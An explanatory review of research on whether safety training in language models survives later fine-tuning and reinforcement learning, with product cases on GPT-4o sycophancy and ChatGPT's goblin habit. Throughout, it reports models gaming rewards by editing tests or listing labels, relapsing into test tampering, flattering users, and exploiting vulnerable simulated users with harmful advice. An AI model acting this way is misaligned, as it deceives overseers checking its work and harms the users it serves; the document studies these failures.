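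$$\Delta S = \eta\, S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,p_i}_{\text{driving force}} \;\underbrace{-\,S\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big]$$

Here a_i is the share of output i among the model's aligned answers, b_i is its share among the misaligned ones, and p_i is its share of the training data. The driving force is positive if the training data look more like the model's aligned answers than its misaligned ones. The rebound force depends only on the model's current answers. Each sum of squares is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the same group, aligned or misaligned, are identical, so it measures how repetitive that group is.

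Suppose 95% of a corrected model's answers are aligned. It uses one refusal for 90% of them and another for the remaining 10%, so the sum of squares is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Its misaligned answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities, so their sum is 0.1. The rebound force is:

$$-0.95 \times 0.82 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = -0.774$$

If the model instead divides its aligned answers evenly among five refusals, the squares of their shares sum to 0.2 and the rebound force is −0.185. Varied refusals therefore weaken the pull against the correction by a factor of about four.

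SFT lowers the scores of common answers most. In the repetitive model, the favorite refusal makes up 85.5% of all answers, so the update lowers its score by 0.855η. In the varied model, each refusal makes up 19% of answers, so its score falls by only 0.19η. In both models, each misaligned answer makes up 0.5% of answers, so its score falls by 0.005η. Misaligned answers therefore become more likely relative to refusals, even if the training data contain nothing harmful.

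Unrelated data usually consist of answers that the model would rarely give to a harmful request. The driving force is then close to zero, so the rebound force determines what happens. Data that resemble the model's own refusals produce a positive driving force that can offset the rebound. If the model trains on its own unselected outputs, the two forces cancel exactly.

The rebound force can also favor a correction. It changes sign when S falls to about 11% with the repetitive refusals above, and to about 33% with the varied ones. A model that mostly gives the same bad answer therefore tends to drift back toward good ones. This differs from elasticity, because the formula has no term for pretraining.

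Under this formula, whether a more heavily corrected model reverts faster can also depend on the scale of measurement. If S is 99% instead of 95% and the refusals are equally repetitive, the rebound force is slightly stronger, at −0.811, so the score falls slightly faster in log-odds. But in percentage points it initially falls only about a fifth as fast, because the rate is also multiplied by S(1 − S), which is much smaller at 99%.

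For longer answers, the full theorem adds up the effects at every token. Early tokens tend to contribute more, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training works mainly through the start of an answer. The theorem also replaces the identity assumption with a general kernel, a set of numbers that measure how much training on one token in one context changes the scores of tokens in other contexts. The kernel matters especially for unrelated data, because training on a recipe can weaken refusals only if the update also changes the model's scores on harmful requests.

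### Testing whether varied refusals last longer

Huang and colleagues compared four sets of refusals to the same harmful requests. The first repeated a single sentence, and the second used ten similar sentences. For the third, a language model wrote a separate refusal for each request. The fourth contained those refusals rewritten in ten styles, including witty, poetic and technical. The researchers trained copies of Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 on each set, then trained them further on either harmful answers or the Alpaca dataset.

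The copies trained on more varied refusals had higher safety rates before the later training. They also lost safety more slowly than the others when the researchers compared them at the same safety rate. This was true for both kinds of later training. The Alpaca result is more relevant here because Alpaca contains little that would directly favor harmful answers.

Variety may not be the only cause, because the individually written refusals also differ in content from the stock sentences, and the model may have learned more from them than a wider choice of wording. Still, the result resembles Yoon and colleagues' finding that unlearning lasted longer when they reworded the questions. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be transcripts of honest solutions to many kinds of tasks, reached in different ways, instead of one stock response to every temptation to edit the tests.

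Huang and colleagues also looked for rebound in three settings: safety, the sentiment of film reviews, and emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data, such as bad advice, makes a model misbehave much more broadly. They used base models that had been briefly trained on Alpaca to help them follow instructions. In each setting, they trained the models in one direction and then in the other. The models quickly returned to their original scores, no matter how long the first stage lasted. Bad behavior was also unstable, as a few steps of training on good advice removed most of the emergent misalignment.

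These experiments agree with the theory's general predictions but don't measure the forces directly, which would be impractical in a model this large. The main theorem applies only to SFT, although some of the intermediate results could extend to other methods. It also assumes that the kernel stays fairly stable, which is plausible for short fine-tuning but not for pretraining. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether this assumption holds at industrial scale. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a coding agent that trains for thousands of steps with GRPO, because GRPO isn't SFT and the kernel may not stay stable for that long.

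### Why a lost correction is quicker to restore

Two models with the same alignment score can respond differently to the same training. Suppose that before a correction, a model refuses 5% of harmful requests, and a particular sentence makes up a tenth of those refusals. The developers train the model to use that sentence, and later training brings the refusal rate back down to 5%. The score is the same as before the correction, but the sentence might now make up 60% of the refusals. If the developers repeat the correction, the driving force starts at 0.6 instead of 0.1.

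Huang and colleagues call this the rehearsal priming effect. To test it, they trained models toward a behavior for different lengths of time, then reversed the training until each model's score was within half a percentage point of its original value for safety and sentiment, or within 3 points for misalignment. When they repeated the original training, the models that had spent longest on it the first time learned fastest. This happened for safety, for positive and negative film reviews, and for emergent misalignment.

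The models' probabilities also retained a trace of the first stage. Before any training on the safe answers, Gemma-2 gave the tokens in them a typical probability of about 25%. A copy that had trained on those answers for 1,024 steps, and whose safety rate had since returned to its original level, still gave them about 35%. Shorter first stages left smaller traces. Huang and colleagues point out that a pull toward the pretrained distribution, as in elasticity, doesn't by itself explain why the trace depends on the length of the first stage.

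Guo and colleagues found that such a repair can take very few examples. After training on 100 harmless examples had undone their models' safety training, 10 safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. In the Llama model with the heavier correction, starting the model's answers with an apology reduced harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% without any further training.

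The same logic applies to an old misbehavior. If a coding agent learned to tamper with tests before it was corrected, the few times it still tampers may follow the pattern it learned. A handful of similar transcripts in later training data would then have a strong effect. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, models that had recovered from emergent misalignment became broadly misaligned again after only a few steps of training on bad advice. If the theory is right, an agent with a long history of tampering is probably more dangerous than one with a short history, even if both now tamper equally rarely.

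### Filtering out the most disruptive examples

If some training examples cause more of the return than others, developers may be able to leave those examples out. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that elasticity acts mainly through examples with large gradients. An example's gradient describes how its loss changes with each of the model's weights, and it is usually large when the model's own answer would have been very different from the example's.

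They selected 3,000 of Dolly's roughly 15,000 examples in different ways and trained two safety-trained models on each selection.

| Training examples | Harmful answers, Qwen2.5 | Harmful answers, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random choice | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Gradients closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The large-gradient examples also left both models' predictions closer to those of the pretrained version. For Llama, the KL divergence from the pretrained version was 0.51 after training on these examples and 0.68 after training on the moderate ones. Elasticity would produce this result, but so might training that erodes a correction for any other reason.

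Bach and colleagues therefore checked whether large gradients point from the corrected weights back toward the pretrained ones. They found only a weak tendency, in parts of the last layer that differed between the two models. In one part of Llama's last layer, the average similarity to that direction was 0.104 for large gradients and 0.102 for moderate ones. They found no such tendency in the middle layers.

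A simpler explanation may be the length of the answers. Those with the largest gradients averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the moderate group, and many came from classification tasks or questions with short factual answers. The models normally write at greater length, so these examples taught them a very different format. Safety training has most of its effect on the opening tokens of an answer, and a short answer contains little else. Learning to answer briefly might therefore disrupt refusals without any special pull toward pretraining. Bach and colleagues did not test this possibility.

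Whatever the cause, filtering the training data reduced harmful answers. The method leaves out examples with unusually high or low loss, computes gradients for the rest of each batch, and trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. It was tested on models trained first on general instructions, then on mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, harmful answers fell from 36.7% with ordinary training to 10.2% with filtering on Qwen2.5, and from 44.2% to 18.3% on Llama-3.1. Training on the same number of randomly chosen examples gave 31.1% and 31.9%, so using less data explains only part of the improvement. Average performance on the new tasks was about the same as with ordinary training or slightly better, but the method required 51% more computation.

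Gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradients, reduced harmful answers on Qwen2.5 only to 31.2%. Bach and colleagues conclude that the choice of examples matters, not just the size of the updates. The comparison is weak, though, because their optimizer, a version of Adam, rescales updates after clipping.

Guo and colleagues had less success with two existing filters based on the direction of gradients, which they used to choose the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety training. With one filter, the Llama models still gave harmful answers to 53% to 55% of requests, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. With the other, the most heavily corrected model did worse than with random examples. The two studies also trained the models differently. Bach and colleagues' four-stage experiment used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.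 In Guo and colleagues' experiments, LoRA alone cut harmful answers in the heavily corrected Llama model from 59.6% to 11.0% after 100 examples, though the rate rose to 31.2% after 5,000.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a reason why avoiding harmful directions at the start may not be enough. They assume that safety depends heavily on a small number of directions in the space of weights, and that the updates for an unrelated task initially avoid them. If g is the task's gradient at the start and ∇g describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, the weights θ after a short training time t have moved by:

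$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

The first term avoids the sensitive directions, but the second may not, because the gradient changes direction during training. If it doesn't, movement in the sensitive directions grows with t². The loss of safety is proportional to the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training. At that rate, doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden collapse.

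Springer and colleagues tested the idea that damage depends on movement in sensitive directions, but did not test the fourth-power growth. When they trained all the weights of two small models, a score based on this movement separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. The score failed for one set of 100 Alpaca examples and did not clearly predict the damage from LoRA. Their argument is strongest against filters that developers apply once, before training. Bach and colleagues' method selects examples again for every batch, so it can respond to changes during training. However, it uses only the size of each gradient, so it could still keep an example that pushes the model in a harmful direction.

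## Does learning from its own outputs protect a corrected language model?

In the experiments on unrelated data, people or other models wrote the training answers. In reinforcement learning, a model trains mostly on answers it has just produced. This removes one way a correction can wear away, because training on a model's own answers without favoring some over others doesn't shift the model in any direction on average.

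### Why a model's own outputs have no average effect

Suppose a model writes answers to a prompt x and then goes through SFT on all of them, good and bad. Each answer y moves the weights θ along the gradient of its log-probability, the direction that makes that answer more likely. Under the model's own probabilities, these gradients average to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

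The last step works because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, whatever the weights are.

If the two-option coding agent tampers with the tests 1% of the time, 100 of its outputs contain one case of tampering on average. SFT on that case raises the log-odds of tampering by 0.99h, where h is the learning rate. SFT on each of the 99 honest attempts lowers them by 0.01h, for a total of 0.99h, so the log-odds don't change.

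The two forces in Huang and colleagues' formula cancel for the same reason. In the earlier example, 95% of a model's answers were aligned and it nearly always used the same refusal, which gave a rebound force of −0.774. If the model trains on its own outputs, the share of each answer in the training data equals its share of the model's answers. The driving force is then:

$$S\sum_i a_i^2 - (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2 = 0.95 \times 0.82 - 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.774$$

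In the full theorem, the same kernel multiplies both forces, so they cancel there too, however strongly training on one prompt affects the answers to another. On average, training a model on its own recipes doesn't weaken its refusals, although training it on someone else's recipes can.

Individual updates still move the model at random. With h at 0.1, a thousand updates on single outputs would typically shift the log-odds of tampering up or down by about 0.3. That would leave a 1% tampering rate between about 0.7% and 1.4%.

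### What upsets the balance

Reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's gradient by the answer's reward r. Since the gradients alone average to zero, the average update is a covariance, which measures how reward and gradient vary together:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi\big] = \text{Cov}\big(r,\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi\big)$$

If every answer earns the same reward, the covariance is zero and the model doesn't change on average. If tampering earns more than honest work, the update makes tampering more likely.

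Filtering has the same effect as giving a reward of 1 to the answers that developers keep and 0 to the rest. Suppose the agent tampers 1% of the time, tampering always passes the tests, and honest attempts pass 30% of the time. If the developers keep only the outputs that pass, tampering makes up about 3.3% of the training data. If they train the agent until it matches that data and repeat the process, its tampering rate rises to 10%, 27% and 56% in the next three rounds.

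Stale data can also bring a behavior back, even without a reward or filter. In the two-option model, SFT on outputs from a version that tampered with probability q changes the log-odds by h(q − p) per example on average. If a correction has lowered tampering from 30% to 1%, training on unfiltered outputs from before the correction pushes the rate back toward 30%. Training on the corrected agent's current outputs leaves the log-odds unchanged on average, because q = p.

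A reward for one task can also change behavior on another, because the model uses the same weights for both. The Pong agent in Saunders and colleagues' experiment learned on-policy, but updates that rewarded ordinary play appear to have raised the probability of the forbidden move. The zero-average argument therefore doesn't guarantee that on-policy reinforcement learning preserves a correction. Experiments are needed to measure how much it damages the correction compared with SFT.

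### Reinforcement learning and SFT compared

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use. They trained some copies with SFT and others with GRPO, which rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. They then tested each copy on unrelated skills, such as common-sense reasoning and programming. A model trained more gently forgets less but also learns less, so they trained dozens of copies with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach.

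The copies trained with GRPO improved on the new task while their other scores hardly changed. Those trained with SFT lost other skills as they improved. The loss was most severe when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp decline in other skills. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem. They trained a simple network on pictures of digits and clothing, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many solutions were equally good. Suppose the network gives the label 4 a probability of 40%, the label 8 a probability of 10%, and odd labels the remaining 50%. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of correct answers the network already gives, so it tends toward 80% for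 4 and 20% for 8. The KL divergence of that policy from the original is about 0.69. An SFT dataset might instead label every such picture 8, and a policy that matched those labels would be just as correct but have a divergence of 2.30.

How much a network's outputs had changed on the digit task, measured by KL divergence, predicted how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the network. Measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

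Reinforcement learning seems to stay close to the original model because it trains on on-policy data, meaning the model's own outputs. The researchers compared four methods on the science questions. Two used the model's own answers and two used answers from elsewhere, and one of each pair also trained the model away from wrong answers. Both on-policy methods kept more of the old skills, and training away from wrong answers made little difference. They also prove that policy gradient with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the perfect policy nearest the starting point. The proof assumes that any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed, which a neural network doesn't guarantee.

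SFT can forget as little as reinforcement learning if it trains on suitable answers. In the digit task, SFT on labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning itself. The answers a model trains on therefore seem to matter more than the algorithm.

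Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then measured the average drop in performance on other tasks, including two sets of safety tests. GRPO caused no noticeable drop, while SFT on answers from a larger model caused a substantial one. Lowering the learning rate for SFT made the drop smaller but also reduced the gain on the new task.

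The researchers also compared training on a model's current outputs with training on its old ones. Before training, they had each model write answers and kept the correct ones for SFT. Models trained on this fixed set lost much more performance on other tasks than models trained with GRPO did for the same gain on the target task, even though they had written every answer themselves. When the researchers collected new answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting fell substantially. Slightly outdated data can therefore give much of the benefit, which is useful because large training systems rarely have fully up-to-date data.

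The KL penalty was not the main cause. Removing it from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following.

Chen and colleagues use simulations to explain why reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, although the opposite is often expected. The expectation arises because SFT penalizes a model for missing any answer in the target data, which might keep its probability spread widely, while reinforcement learning tends to concentrate on whatever earns reward. SFT did forget slightly less when the policy was a single bell curve. By the time each method had learned 90% of the new task, the overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 with SFT and 0.70 with reinforcement learning. When the policy had two separate peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, reinforcement learning moved the second peak and left the first almost untouched. SFT took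 some probability from the old peak, and the overlap fell by 0.12. A language model is probably more like the second case because it can do many different things.

A method that keeps a model close to its corrected starting point can preserve the model's skills and still bring back a rare suppressed behavior. Skills such as arithmetic involve a large share of a model's answers to a prompt, so losing them would move the model far from where it started. A suppressed behavior involves very few answers, so its return changes the model much less. If tampering rises from 0.01% to 1.5% of answers, it becomes 150 times as common, but the policy's KL divergence from the original is only about 0.06.

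### Safety after training on mathematics and code

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, gave harmful requests to six models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program checks each answer, as it can for a mathematics problem or a piece of code. The average rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after this training. In two models trained with SFT on examples of reasoning, it rose by about 25 points.

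The average covers base models, which had no correction to lose, as well as safety-trained chat models. The table gives the rate of harmful answers on the largest of the five test sets (1,000 requests).

| Starting model | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
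| Qwen2.5-7B, base | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | Reinforcement learning, code (GRPO) | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

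Both large falls are in a base model. All three chat models gave harmful answers slightly more often after reinforcement learning, and in the 32-billion-parameter model the increase is larger than sampling error would easily explain. On the four smaller test sets, that model's rate rose or fell by no more than about 2.5 points. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have weakened the correction slightly, and much less than SFT did. The comparison with SFT is rough, because other teams had trained the two SFT models on different data.

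Cho and colleagues offer a proof that safety needn't change at all. They divide a model's possible answers to a prompt into patterns r, each with a success rate g(r) and a safety rate s(r). With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each pattern by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The average safety rate then changes by:

$$\frac{\text{Cov}\big(s(r),\, w(r)\big)}{\mathbb{E}[w(r)]}$$

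If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. This is plausible for mathematics, where a correct proof is no more harmful than a wrong one. The two-option coding agent, however, succeeds by tampering. With β at 0.1, the same formula gives the rise in tampering expected from reward pressure, from 0.01% to 69%.

When independence fails, the paper gives a limit on the change, but the limit can be too loose to help. The researchers used very small penalties, with β at 0.001 or less. At that strength, if half of a model's answers were already correct, the limit would allow the safety rate to change by 100 percentage points.

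The proof also treats each prompt separately, as if a model could change its answers to mathematics problems without affecting its other answers. This leaves out shared weights, which are the most likely reason training on mathematics would weaken a refusal. The measured rates are better evidence than the proof about whether such training weakens refusals.

### Rewarding harmful advice

To test directly whether on-policy learning protects a correction, researchers would suppress a behavior, continue reinforcement learning under a reward that could favor that behavior, and track how often it occurs. The experiments on mathematics, code and general skills used rewards unrelated to the behavior that safety training had suppressed. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They used GRPO to make 11 safety-trained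 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, more popular with simulated users, some of whom wanted harmful advice.

The researchers built three settings. In the therapy setting, the model acts as a therapist for people with problems such as heavy drinking. In the advice setting, it is a general assistant, and users ask it whether to start doing something harmful. In the political setting, users ask its opinion on political questions.

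Half the users are gameable, meaning they reward a model for telling them what they want to hear. The others prefer cautious or balanced answers. The model gets clues about which kind of user it is talking to. In the therapy setting, its notes describe some patients as easily persuaded, while in the other two settings it has to judge from how the user writes. In one advice example, a 23-year-old who hoped to become a fashion model asked about taking up smoking to stay thin. After training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model encouraged the idea.

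At each of 300 steps, the model wrote five answers to each of two users, and another language model estimated how satisfied each user would be. A separate language model scored the answers for harm from 1 to 10, and its scores agreed with those of three human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. The main measure is the harmful-exploitation gap:

$$\text{gap}(t) = \text{harm}_{\text{gameable}}(t) - \text{harm}_{\text{other}}(t)$$

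Each model's result is the largest gap it reached during training. The gap measures whether a model learns to single out vulnerable users, so a model that became equally harmful to everyone would have a gap of zero.

To test whether safety training made a difference, Eshuijs and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with the base versions of two 7-billion-parameter models. Both base models developed large gaps, similar to those of the smallest chat models. The same-size chat versions developed little or no gap under the same reward. The researchers' explanation describes the sampling barrier in a real language model: a safety-trained model rarely produces harmful advice, so GRPO has little of it to reinforce.

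In the therapy setting, the models could also earn higher ratings without encouraging anyone to drink, because gameable users preferred answers that asked them questions. The larger models earned high rewards mostly with such answers.

The comparison covers two pairs of models in one setting, and chat models differ from base models in more than safety training. The runs were also short. Each model wrote about 1,500 answers to gameable users, so a harmful answer with a probability of 0.0001 had only about a 14% chance of appearing even once. In a longer run, some of the chat models might have found the harmful strategy.

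The researchers conclude that off-policy training would bypass this protection, but they did not test this. They point to an earlier study by Williams and colleagues, in which harmful behavior emerged reliably. That team collected 160 conversations at a time and trained on the ten best and ten worst, so a single unusual answer with a high reward could strongly influence the model. Those conversations also came from the model being trained, so the difference between the two studies has more to do with how they selected outputs than with where the outputs came from.

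### When the protection fails

In the therapy setting, larger models developed smaller gaps, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and gap. The correlation was positive in the advice setting (+0.81) and the political setting (+0.72), so larger models exploited gameable users more in both. The political result is less secure because it depends heavily on one or two of the models.

The therapy and advice settings are otherwise so similar that the researchers could turn the advice setting into the therapy setting step by step. When they told the model it was a therapist, larger models were no longer more harmful than smaller ones. Adding notes that described the user as vulnerable then had a small and uncertain effect. The larger models became clearly safer, as in the therapy setting, only after the researchers also removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond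 better to an explicit reason for caution, and to be better at noticing from a user's tone that encouragement will earn a high rating.

The most worrying case for a developer is a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. In the therapy setting, its gap stayed flat for the first half of training, then rose sharply and ended above those of the two smaller Qwen models. A developer who had stopped the test at step 150 would have judged it safe, because its early answers showed no sign of the later rise. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that safety training held the model back at first, and that once this failed, its greater ability made it more effective at exploiting users. The two-option model follows the same pattern, with a long period of apparent safety followed by a rapid climb.

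The researchers did not measure how harmful each chat model was before its developers corrected it, so the rise may include behavior the model learned for the first time. They also did not train a matched model on outside data for comparison. The results therefore show that safety training can hold or fail under on-policy learning, but not how much of the difference comes from learning on-policy.

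### What happens when cheating pays

Experiments on reward hacking put more pressure on a model, because cheating can earn full reward when honest work earns none. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abandon a method it was supposed to use. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, models had to find a general rule behind a set of examples, such as "trains with red cars go east." Models trained with verifiable rewards instead listed the correct label for each example, which passed the automated check without stating a rule.

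In the Countdown-Code experiments, a small amount of cheating in the SFT data was enough to make Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheat heavily under GRPO, while the smaller models cheated much less. As a control, Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples, about 190 of 15,600, and repeated the same SFT and reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B, the model that had cheated most. The model could still edit the test file, and real and fake solutions still earned the same reward. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model learned to solve about 78% of the problems honestly. With the cheating examples included, it had ended up cheating in 96% of its attempts when it always chose its most probable output.

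The control is good evidence that on-policy learning can protect a model, since a model that didn't already tend to cheat trained safely under a flawed reward. The original run shows that this protection is easily lost.

The researchers also tested SFT datasets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating, all larger shares than in the original dataset. Three models with about 3 billion parameters began to cheat sooner when the share was higher. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B, cheated in fewer than 20% of its attempts after SFT on the original dataset, but reached about 80% with each of the larger shares. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters never learned to cheat from the original dataset, and the researchers don't know why.

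Cheating also spread to tasks outside the training data. The researchers gave three of the models ordinary Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark, along with some of the tests for each. Another language model judged whether each program that passed those tests involved cheating, such as copying the expected answers into the code. Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate rose from 3% before any training to 38% after SFT and reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 3% after SFT but rose to 17% after reinforcement learning, which used only arithmetic puzzles. On-policy learning on one task can therefore increase an unwanted behavior on another, even when the behavior takes a different form there.

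Penalizing cheating reduced it, even when a fake solution still earned some reward. In one set of runs, a fake solution earned between 0.25 and 0.75 instead of 1, while a failed honest attempt earned 0. Cheating fell below 20% in all of these runs, and larger penalties reduced it more. This fits the break-even rule for reward pressure, under which an honest attempt has a higher average reward once its chance of success exceeds 25% if a fake solution earns 0.25, or 75% if it earns 0.75.

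Nobody had corrected these models after they learned to cheat, so their cheating was not the return of a suppressed behavior. Wu and Tang's experiment comes closer because its two models stopped rewriting the tests and later resumed, although they had stopped because of failure rather than correction. This happened in all five repetitions for each model. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9% of test problems when it had the chance, and Llama-3.2-3B on 78.9%.

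Wu and Tang suspected that the models went back to cheating because honest work earned too little reward, and they tested this in two ways. They first replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly and never went back to cheating, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of the easier problems, still went back to it.

They then kept the easier problems and limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update. At each step, a model wrote 256 programs, and at most 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 of the correct ones counted. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. With these limits, even Phi-4-mini relapsed on problems it had been solving honestly.

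## What has happened when agents kept learning after deployment?

Companies rarely publish how often a deployed model misbehaves before and after an update, so most of the evidence from real products comes from accounts that developers wrote after something went wrong. Two accounts from OpenAI and one from the coding company Cursor are detailed enough to compare with laboratory results. They describe different problems. A suppressed behavior can return, but a model can also find a new exploit in a faulty reward or inherit a habit from training data that an older model wrote.

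### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and it became noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users even when that didn't serve them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, then with reinforcement learning on several rewards. The rewards score qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their weights shape the final model. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

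Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." The new reward probably also encouraged sycophancy, because users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. A modest change in weights can reverse an incentive. Suppose the main signal takes 1 point from a flattering answer and users' ratings add 2. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and the rest on ratings, the answer loses 0.4 points overall, but with 60% on the main signal it gains 0.2.

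OpenAI's automated evaluations before release found no problem, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak check on this change because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up from users should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

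The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

Of the three product cases, this one most closely resembles the return of a suppressed behavior, because one part of the reward had restrained sycophancy, and sycophancy increased when that part lost influence. Something similar happens in constrained reinforcement learning when the penalty falls, although there an algorithm lowers it, while here the developers weakened the restraint by accident.

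However, OpenAI gives no sycophancy rates for the versions before and after the update, so the size of the increase is unknown. The company also describes post-training as starting from a pretrained base model, so the April version may have come from a new run with a different mixture of rewards rather than from further training of the version it replaced. If so, the behavior returned in the product, but no single network learned to avoid flattery and then started flattering again.

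### Why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins

A second case began with a harmless verbal habit. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The models were using these creatures in metaphors. The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and the company looked for a cause.

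Most mentions of goblins came from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. The model's instructions for Nerdy were to be playful and to undercut pretension with its language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained part of this, but OpenAI also found a cause in training. It compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin." The reward was meant to encourage the Nerdy style, but in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, it tended to score answers with those words higher.

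This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. During training, however, mentions of goblins and gremlins also increased without those instructions. They remained much rarer there but grew by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions per 1,000 answers rose from 10 to 30 with the instructions, they might rise from 0.1 to 0.3 without them. Rewarding answers to one kind of prompt had changed answers to others, as in the experiments where training on arithmetic puzzles increased cheating on Python problems.

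The company also describes a loop that could make the habit stronger over time:

1. The reward favors playful answers, and some of these mention goblins.
2. The model mentions goblins more often in the answers it writes during training.
3. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for SFT.
4. The examples make the next model more likely to mention goblins.

Rewards and filters favor some answers over others, and a later model trains on text from an earlier one, so this isn't neutral training on a model's own answers. Even a small preference for goblins can therefore grow with each round, much as tampering did when developers kept only the coding agent's passing outputs.

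OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and other creatures in GPT-5.4's answers fell. If former Nerdy users began getting ordinary answers, mentions of goblins would fall by about two thirds without any change to the weights, so the drop doesn't show that the model had lost the habit.

GPT-5.5 then used the words more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy personality. Its training had begun before the company found the cause, and a search of its SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

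GPT-5.5 therefore inherited the goblin habit. The earlier fall in goblins came from removing a personality, so no correction had suppressed the behavior in the network. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the old examples from that of the reward, which may still have been in place for part of GPT-5.5's training. It also relied on comparing existing models and datasets. Training two copies of a model, one with the goblin examples and one without, would test the examples' effect more directly.

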